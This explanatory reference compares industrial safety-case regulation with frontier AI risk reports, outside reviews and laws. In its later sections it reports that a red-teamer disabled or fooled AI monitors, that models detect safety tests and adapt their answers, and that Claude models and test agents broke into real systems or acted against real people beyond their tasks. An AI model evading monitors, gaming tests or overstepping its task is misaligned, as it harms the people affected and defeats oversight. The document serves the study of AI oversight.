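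Leveson went further in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), writing that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied in a review with the same title (2011, revised 2014) that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data did not support it. He is right about the missing source, but his data don't settle the matter, because the series begins in the late 1990s, several years after the first safety cases. Even a proven difference would be weak evidence against safety cases, since drilling into high-pressure gas may be more dangerous than flying, however each is regulated.

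Wilkinson also complained that Leveson had relied too much on the Nimrod and neglected a 2003 review of the British system by Vectra, a consultancy working for HSE. Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in a structured way until they wrote one. But the review's title describes the benefits as "perceived", so it adds to the evidence about opinions of safety cases, not about their effect on accident rates.

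### The American debate after Deepwater Horizon

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people, many observers wanted the United States to adopt Britain's safety case system, which gave Americans a practical reason to ask whether it worked. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) reports that an industry task force, the drilling contractors' association and the American Petroleum Institute all recommended safety cases. Some companies later had second thoughts because they feared long delays before new wells could start producing. Unfamiliarity was hardly a reason to object, since nine of the ten international drilling contractors in the Gulf had already worked with safety cases elsewhere.

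The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended an approach "similar to" the safety case, in which each operator would assess and manage its own facility's risks. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation* objected that this would leave safety to the discretion of each facility's managers.

Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland and the Center's president, made the fullest argument against importing the system. In *Lessons from the North Sea*, she pointed out that the American regulator had 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf, or about 60 facilities for each inspector. When HSE was preparing to assess the first offshore safety cases, it had 108 inspectors and would soon receive 216 cases, or two for each inspector. To match that ratio, the United States would have needed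 around 1,750 inspectors. Many of the Gulf's facilities are small and would need less attention, but the gap is so wide that 60 inspectors still could not review 3,500 safety cases properly.

Steinzor also objected that only the company, the regulator and sometimes workers' representatives may see a whole British safety case. She thought this secrecy and the level of risk that the British system tolerates both conflicted with American law. Secrecy also prevents outside engineers who might notice a mistake from reading the document, and researchers from collecting a representative set of cases to study.

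Steinzor's remaining argument was that HSE's inspectors had found alarming neglect on British platforms during Key Programme 3. Paterson, writing for the same symposium, took those findings as a sign that a basically sound approach needed improvement. We can't tell from the inspections who was right, because HSE had no comparable platforms under prescriptive rules to inspect. The two disagreed less about what to do. Paterson also saw good reasons not to adopt the British system wholesale, though he thought the United States could learn from its long and difficult development.

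The United States eventually required companies to have Safety and Environmental Management Systems. Weaver (2014) writes in *The Role of the Regulator* that the new system was meant to copy many of the principles of the safety case and to make each company accountable for finding and reducing its major hazards. Weaver then asks how the government's safety agency would fit into it. The question matters because an American company could do much of the same analysis as a British one without a regulator ever probing its argument.

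### Leveson's case against arguing for safety

Leveson had advised the presidential commission and helped to write its report, but she had reservations about its support for safety cases. She testified that people "look for evidence that supports the goal they are trying to achieve", a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. An engineer asked to show that a rig is safe will collect test results that support that conclusion, and may not look for a test that could contradict it. She also thought that companies could put effort into proving a system safe when they should be designing it to be safe.

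Haddon-Cave had made much the same complaint about the people who wrote military safety cases. Leveson extended it to the people who review them. In a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she described a new goal-setting standard for air traffic control that a very long list of experts on both sides of the Atlantic had produced and checked. Her team examined the supporting analysis and easily found important cases that it had missed. Some of its probabilities, especially those for human behaviour, seemed to her to have no basis. The analysis also assumed that accidents happen only when a component fails, although well-made parts can cause an accident by how they interact.

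This is only one example, and other engineers can't check it because the critic who described it didn't name the standard. It is still worrying, because the reviewers were numerous and well qualified, yet they apparently shared the authors' assumption about how accidents happen. More reviewers with the same training would probably have missed the same cases.

Wilkinson accepted that confirmation bias is a danger and thought a good regulator was the remedy. The British and Australian systems depend on a regulator that rigorously challenges what companies write, and he observed that their inspectors seemed to have higher status and pay than American ones. He criticised Leveson for saying too little about this. Her message on the mailing list can be read as a partial answer. If engineers have no adequate method for working out whether a design meets its goal, even a well-paid reviewer has no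 adequate method either.

British nuclear regulation partly supports each side. Reviewers caught the weakness in the EPR's safety systems from the documents, but ONR missed the gap in EDF's predictions of cracking at Hunterston B. Reviewers seem to do better when two parts of a safety case conflict than when it leaves out a way the system could fail.

### Required tasks as an alternative

Until engineers have something better, Leveson would prefer an approach like MIL-STD-882, an American military standard that requires the developer to carry out specified safety tasks, including a hazard analysis, and to plan how it will apply them. Developers would do this work while they could still change the design. In her testimony she also recommended several checks on the people running an operation:

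- Companies should put safety engineers on the platform, with a part in daily decisions.
- The industry should inspect itself through a body like the one that American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident, which has influence because its reviews affect insurance.
- A group independent of the industry's lobbyists should write technical standards.
- The regulator could appoint expert engineers, some of them company employees, to approve technical work under its supervision, as the American aviation regulator does.

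A list of required tasks lets a reviewer check whether the developer has done each one, but the reviewer must still judge the quality of the work. BAE did a hazard analysis for the Nimrod but did it badly, and the air traffic standard that appalled Leveson also came with an analysis. Wilkinson adds that prescriptive rules rest on an unproven claim, that anyone who follows them will be safe. Leveson acknowledges that her preferred approach is imperfect but thinks it is less dangerous than setting goals that nobody knows how to check.

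The two systems are also more alike than they appear in this argument. Cullen wanted fixed rules alongside the safety case, and British law lists in some detail what an offshore case must contain. A regulator could require Leveson's tasks and also ask for an argument about what the results mean.

Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, tried to list what the two sides disagreed about. He thought they agreed that safety cases need competent reviewers and that purely goal-based rules could lead companies to neglect good design. The one scientific disagreement he identified was whether writing the argument out makes confirmation bias worse. It might, because a fluent argument inclines readers to agree, but it might also help, because readers can challenge a claim only once it is written down.

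Ladkin objected to the term "confirmation bias", and Leveson (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, replied that he was using a much narrower definition than psychologists do. Ladkin's description of the problem is useful whatever it is called. In his account, a reader gets hundreds of pages, doesn't follow half of the mathematics, and can see that honest people worked very hard on the document, so believing the conclusion becomes close to an act of faith. Ladkin also thought that critics of such documents are almost always right about the holes in them, but that many of the systems turn out to be safe. So a reviewer who finds a hole still has to work out whether it matters.

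### Testing the reviewers

Researchers have studied how to write safety cases much more than how to review them. Sujan and colleagues found that several industries had no clear standard for accepting a case, which makes review harder for regulators that already have too few staff. If a rule requires an argument to be "compelling", two inspectors can reasonably disagree about the same document. Each case also has its own structure and evidence, so what an inspector learns from one may not help much with the next.

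Several groups have tried to give reviewers better tools. William Greenwell and others catalogued the kinds of fallacy that appear in safety arguments, so that reviewers would know what to look for. Other groups translated arguments into formal logic, which can show that a conclusion follows from its premises but not that the premises are true.

A third group tried to calculate how confident a reader should be. These methods give each piece of evidence a number and combine the numbers into one for the main claim. The difficulty is in the combining. Suppose a case needs four independent claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in three of them and 10% confident in the fourth. A method that simply averages the figures gives 74%. The chance that all four claims are true is

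0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 9%.

The published methods are more sophisticated than an average, but they have problems too. In a study published by NASA (2016), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway took 12 proposed methods and made small changes to the proposers' own examples. According to a summary by Rushby (2017), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, all 12 could give implausible results. Reviewers should be wary of a safety case that gives its own reliability as a percentage.

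Experiments on people could provide more evidence about confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. His own experiment tested whether the notation people use changes the structure of their arguments. This is relevant to whether a different kind of diagram would help people write better safety cases, but the experiment didn't test whether reviewers catch mistakes.

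Such a test would be much easier to run than a study of accident rates. Researchers could take a real safety case, plant 20 errors in it, such as contradictions between documents and missing hazards, and count how many a group of experienced inspectors found. The inspectors could work from prose, diagrams or a list of completed tasks, which would test Leveson's claim directly. The result would somewhat overstate the inspectors' ability, because people look harder when they know that errors are there. Researchers can also plant only the omissions they have thought of, so the test would not cover those that nobody has thought of, and one of those may be what destroys a platform.

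### Habli's call for evidence

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins warned that advocates of safety cases could lose credibility unless they produced better evidence. All three work at York, where much of the method originated. They described the existing evidence as poor: a few literature reviews, interviews in which practitioners assessed their own work, and accounts of large projects that amounted to detailed anecdotes. Companies keep their cases confidential, and hardly anyone funds this kind of research.

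They also thought that researchers had been asking the wrong question. A safety case always has some effect, if only because it costs money the company could have spent elsewhere, so researchers should ask whether spending that money on, say, maintenance or a stricter technical standard would have prevented more accidents. No straightforward experiment can answer this, because no manager will pay two teams to build the same reactor, one with a safety case and one without.

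Instead, they proposed setting out, step by step, rival accounts of how a safety case might help or harm, then observing engineers at work to see which account fits. One account might be that writing the argument forces engineers to understand their system, so that they notice problems and change the design. A rival account might be that the writing happens in a separate office after the design is complete and takes experienced people away from better work. If the first account is right, a researcher observing the project should see design changes that began when someone tried to write a claim and couldn't support it.

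HSE's early figures partly fit both accounts, since about a tenth of its assessors' notes led to tangible safety improvements and the rest changed only what the company had written. An observational study could examine whether that tenth differed in timing, in the involvement of the people who ran the equipment, or in the kind of question the assessor asked.

### Newer methods and AI-written cases

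Richard Hawkins, one of the three, has since tried to revise the method to address the criticism. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* he accepts that Leveson's objections about bias, late assurance and paperwork describe much current practice. He proposes that the safety case's author write one level of the argument, look for reasons it might be wrong, and deal with them before writing the next. An independent reviewer examines the case once it is complete, and possibly earlier as well. The developer then keeps watching for changes that would undermine it.

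Hawkins illustrates this with a pump that gives patients insulin. The first-level claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use because its makers have dealt with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Under the older method, an author would go straight on to the evidence for each hazard. The new method requires the author to ask first, for example, whether the list of hazards is complete. This should help with the omissions that reviewers find hardest to see, although an author who missed a hazard the first time may miss it again. One worked example can't show whether the method produces safer pumps.

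Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, raised a newer problem in a talk prepared with Rushby, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025), when he asked whether AI would write these documents any better than people do. He distinguished two ways of understanding the struggle. People may produce good cases because of it, or they may produce them despite it, and then a machine that removed the struggle would save time and lose nothing.

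Habli and colleagues had made a related point about automation in general, that engineers may understand their system because they do the work by hand. If so, an AI system could write a better document and leave the company knowing less about its own platform. A reviewer who read only the document would approve of the change. To notice the loss, the reviewer would have to question the engineers without letting them consult the document.

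## What outsiders have found in AI developers' safety arguments

In 2024 researchers proposed that companies training the most capable AI models should write safety cases too. Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, or that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one even though it could. The fourth argument, for later systems, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. Later that year *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, suggested that companies could use safety cases to make their own decisions and governments could use them to regulate.

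Developers now publish documents that are close to safety cases. A system card comes out with a new model and reports the developer's tests of it. A risk report covers a company's models over several months and argues that the risk from them is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, addresses misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) in eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. The seventh is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a disaster could happen, which addresses whether the document is complete. The report also lists the limitations of its argument and includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, evaluates the assessment.

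Anthropic's August risk report runs to 186 pages and rates two of the four dangers it covers worse than in February, though neither above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company credit for disclosing alarming facts it could have withheld, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst, a condition the public has no way to check.

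Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can properly verify these documents yet, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could disprove. Anthropic at least makes explicit claims, but it describes some dangers only as "somewhat unlikely", and no agreed test would disprove such a claim. HSE had the same complaint about offshore operators whose gas detectors had no performance standard.

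### Reviews of the written argument

The main outside reviewer has been METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that employs Cotra. METR has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies have also given it access to their models at no charge.

METR's first review of an Anthropic document, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, appeared in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 acting on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions. METR agreed that the risk was low, though one disagreement slightly reduced its confidence. It acknowledged that its methods would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the review.

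Early in 2026 METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, the first dated 11 February and the second a revision it received on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the first version generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second.

METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued there that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) thought the evidence did not support this conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR found several faults:

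- The sample was too small, the choice of answers too coarse and the framing of the questions poor.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

Some invented numbers show why the sample size matters. Suppose 15 employees answer and all of them say the model cannot do their job. If 18% of the whole staff thought it could, the chance of getting 15 such answers would still be

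0.82^15 ≈ 5%.

A unanimous survey of this size cannot rule out a sizeable minority who disagree. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, as did the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. The survey's faults matter more for later models, because a survey that cannot detect a danger will keep producing reassuring results after the danger becomes real.

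Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR published a second review that allowed for the expected changes, and advised readers to prefer the original. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey answers that the public could not see. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold them. Opus 4.6 was already on the market by then, so the review could improve the argument but not affect the decision to release the model.

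Reviews before a release have been less thorough. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it in September (METR, 2026). METR ran a few of its own tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. HSE's assessors also took an operator's facts as given, but they could rely on a separate inspection programme. Partly for such reasons, METR prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to a check at each release.

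In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the August report, so they could look for gaps in its argument but had to accept Anthropic's account of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

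### The public and private versions of the August report

METR saw far more when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research. Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's own research. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare that sentence with the private version.

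*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of its report was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

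The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. Anthropic's public sentence agreed with its central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. A reader would have thought the question settled. Even a careful reader of the public version could not have found this problem without comparing it with the other document.

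In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so it had not accepted METR's point about July.

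### Eleven weeks with internal data

On the same day, METR published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time METR made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, rather than checking an argument Anthropic had written.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff on the work between 12 August and 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and examined data on staffing, computing power and the use of AI, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

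Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic's employees had a much higher impression of their own speed. Brinsa reports that in informal polls they put it at about 12 times what it would be without the best internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The two figures can both be right, because research includes waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half as it was. The whole then goes

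1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

The AI safety group Redwood Research had already questioned an earlier productivity figure from Anthropic, and suggested that a third party should run such surveys, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

Anthropic kept some control over what METR examined. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through the review, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The check concerned how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

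### What the redactions leave for other readers

Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It listed what it had seen but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better models from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

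The main evidence still open to other readers is METR's analysis of benchmark scores. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast that number had grown since October 2025 with how fast it grew before:

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
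| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Someone with only these results can say that progress probably sped up, by anything from a tenth to nearly threefold. The benchmarks are consistent with a doubling but do not require one. METR's judgement that the rate had roughly doubled therefore rests partly on evidence that nobody else can examine.

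Outsiders working from public information get different answers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used Anthropic's published figures on its code to estimate that AI had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but some of his colleagues disagreed.

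The hidden material on bottlenecks may be the most important, because it bears on whether research will keep accelerating. METR reported no bottleneck that would clearly prevent this, but readers cannot check that finding.

Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy, because evidence of how AI speeds up AI research could show competitors how to do the same, which would add to the danger METR was measuring. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave this reason for the redactions and also said the material was commercially sensitive, but he conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. An offshore operator's safety case is confidential too, but publishing its drawing of a blast wall, for example, would not make other platforms more dangerous. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but wanted Congress to see the full version.

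So most readers can check the reviewer more thoroughly than they can check the evidence. METR disclosed its funding, its conflict of interest and its internal disagreement, and publicly criticised the redactions. It also disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future because of such criticism.

Anthropic began widening METR's access before the assessment came out. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get access like an employee's, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require redactions. The wider access should help METR find mistakes, but it doesn't help readers check METR's findings.

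### Attacking the monitors

Companies often argue that their monitoring would catch a model that tried to do harm. A monitor is usually another AI model that reads the first model's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it plans. A reviewer cannot tell whether the monitors work by reading a description of them.

METR tested Anthropic's monitors during the pilot exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes. METR judged that monitors able to read those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and concluded that current models would find the same attacks very hard. That conclusion holds only while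 monitors can read models' planning.

At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on a similar exercise and found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. An earlier review relied more on the company's word. Before GPT-5's release in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. An ONR inspector would have asked for evidence behind the most important answers.

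Here are the four questions for reviewers from the start of this reference, applied to METR's main reviews in 2026:

| Review | Is the document complete? | Does the conclusion follow? | Is the evidence true? | Does the real system match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | It overlooked partial automation | Not from the evidence given | One survey answer miscounted | METR's own tests supported the conclusion |
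| August report, misalignment | Judged from the internal report | Judged from the internal report | Taken as given | Not examined |
| August report, automated research | Public version omitted the uncertainty | Yes on risk, doubtful on the threshold | Compared with internal data | Records and interviews only |
| Acceleration at Anthropic | METR chose its own evidence, within limits | Outsiders cannot fully check | Internal data and interviews | METR did not use the unreleased models |
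| Monitors at Anthropic | – | – | – | A person could fool them |
| Monitors at OpenAI | – | – | – | Vulnerable; repairs unverified |

The two exercises that attacked a working safeguard both found weaknesses. This is a small sample, but offshore inspectors also found weaknesses when they went from reading safety cases to testing deluge systems.

Anthropic found a comparable fault in its own safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap, and it worsened its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. A document describing how Anthropic meant the classifier to work could not have revealed the gap.

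### Models that suspect a test

Much of the evidence in a risk report comes from tests of how models behave. In August, for example, Anthropic relied partly on its own alignment assessment to support its claim that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. This kind of evidence depends on a model behaving in tests as it would in ordinary use.

The assumption is getting weaker. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when someone is testing them (*OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

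The effect on a test result could be large. Imagine a model that never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 trials, only 40 trials show its ordinary behaviour, and the expected number of failures is

40 × 0.05 = 2.

The measured failure rate would be 0.2%, which is 25 times too low, and there would be about a 13% chance of seeing no failures. Real models may be nothing like this hypothetical one. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, or believe it and behave the same way anyway. A reviewer cannot tell from the score alone which of these happened. Offshore tests that moved a fire damper with a signal from the control room had the same weakness.

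Anthropic acknowledged in August, in its list of limitations, that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Inconsistencies in the data or tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested, so testers can make the set-up more realistic. Developers can also monitor models in real use, as OpenAI does inside the company. But the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening too. A developer that relies on monitoring to make up for unreliable tests therefore needs separate evidence that its monitors still work.

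### Cybersecurity tests that reached the internet

Cybersecurity tests in 2026 failed in a more basic way. In these tests, a model tries to break into a computer system that is normally cut off from the outside world. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet.

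In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

A reviewer who read that the tests were isolated would have had no reason to doubt it. Someone could have checked by trying to reach an outside address from the test network before the model started work, just as a look in the Nimrod's bay would have shown that its fire protection system did not exist.

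These incidents also make test awareness look more dangerous. The Claude models treated real systems as part of a simulation and broke into them, so a model that often suspects a test could be a hazard in ordinary use. People usually worry that such a model will get misleading scores, because it behaves well when it suspects a test and worse in real use.

The AI Security Institute also had an incident, although it had not misconfigured anything. It had deliberately given AI agents internet access for a cybersecurity test, to match the tools an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its highest-risk tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and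 reassessed how it designs them. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

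## Powers, standards and time for reviewing frontier AI

METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic about a model's risks, but it cannot stop Anthropic from releasing the model. HSE and ONR can stop a company from operating. They also had an agreed legal standard to apply and, usually, months or years in which to apply it. Reviewers of frontier AI have few of these advantages:

| Condition | Offshore | Nuclear | Nimrod | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
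|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | HSE must accept the case | ONR consents at each stopping point | The ministry approved its own case | No one has to approve a release |
| Acceptable risk | ALARP | ALARP and numerical targets | ALARP and risk ratings | Each company's own thresholds |
| Access | Inspectors go aboard | Inspectors visit, but rely on company data | Possible, barely used | Mostly by agreement with the company |
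| Reviewers | 108 inspectors for the first 216 cases | Specialists, in short supply | An adviser who had not read the reports | Small teams |
| Who picks the reviewer | The state, though operators pick verifiers | The state | The ministry | Usually the company |
| Time | Two years for the first cases | Often years | Aircraft already flying | None required |

### Power to withhold permission

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and the laws share much of their wording. California's has applied since January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The other two are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

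| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Risk summaries | Publish by the day of release | Same | Same |
| Filing needed to operate | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |

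Neither these laws nor the European Union's AI Act requires a company to have a safety argument accepted before it trains or releases a model. Large developers in the three states must publish summaries of their risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" a release, so they don't have to publish them in advance.

New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model without a current filing. The filing covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it is not a safety licence. New York's new oversight office can write rules and ask for more information, but the Act gives it no power to reject a filing because a model is dangerous.

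The laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500m a year. The first limit measures computation, not ability, so the laws don't cover a leading model trained with fewer operations. California's technology department must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition.

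A $1m fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties. If HSE rejects an offshore operator's safety case, the operator loses all the platform's production.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, *Article 93* of the EU AI Act has allowed it to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that the maximum fine for Google's parent, Alphabet, would exceed €9bn. However, a recall cannot retrieve copies of a model that the company has already published for anyone to download.

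The Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If a company offers commitments in a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. HSE also preferred to negotiate, but offshore companies faced a deadline after which they would have had to shut down, whereas an AI company can keep selling its model during the talks.

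The American federal government has only a voluntary scheme. An order in June gave agencies up to 30 days with a new model but no authority to approve or block it, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August the government finished a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but it had not published the framework in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports.

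*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were then negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but its text had not been published and the extent of the blocking power was still under discussion. A separate proposal in June would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Either measure could end the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

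### Each company sets its own limit

All three state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. Piper Alpha killed enough people to meet the casualty threshold, but the loss of XV230 did not.

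This definition covers how bad an accident would be, but not how unlikely the company has to make it. The company decides how unlikely in its "frontier AI framework", a published document that sets out how it measures and limits these risks. It then has to follow the framework or face a fine. Offshore operators are also bound by rules they wrote themselves, but only after HSE has judged those rules. An AI company can rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could raise a threshold it was about to cross.

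Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), three researchers at the University of York, think the British ALARP test could help. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they point out that the usual method of multiplying an accident's severity by its likelihood breaks down if the accident could end humanity, because the severity seems infinite. The ALARP test is instead whether another safeguard would cost grossly more than it is worth.

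But ALARP also needs an estimate of likelihood. Suppose a safeguard would remove a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. It would save

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected lives,

which are worth about £18bn at HSE's current value. If the company had to spend up to ten times the benefit, it would have to spend up to £181bn. If the chance were one in a billion, the limit would be £181m. No reviewer can yet tell which estimate is closer. British inspectors can usually fall back on established good practice instead, but AI developers have little of it.

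### Auditors who see more than the state

From 2028, an Illinois auditor will have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The Act leaves open whether the auditor may test the model.

Illinois receives only a redacted copy of the audit report from the company, and officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. The auditor that the company hires may therefore know more than the state does. A British regulator, by contrast, can read the whole safety case.

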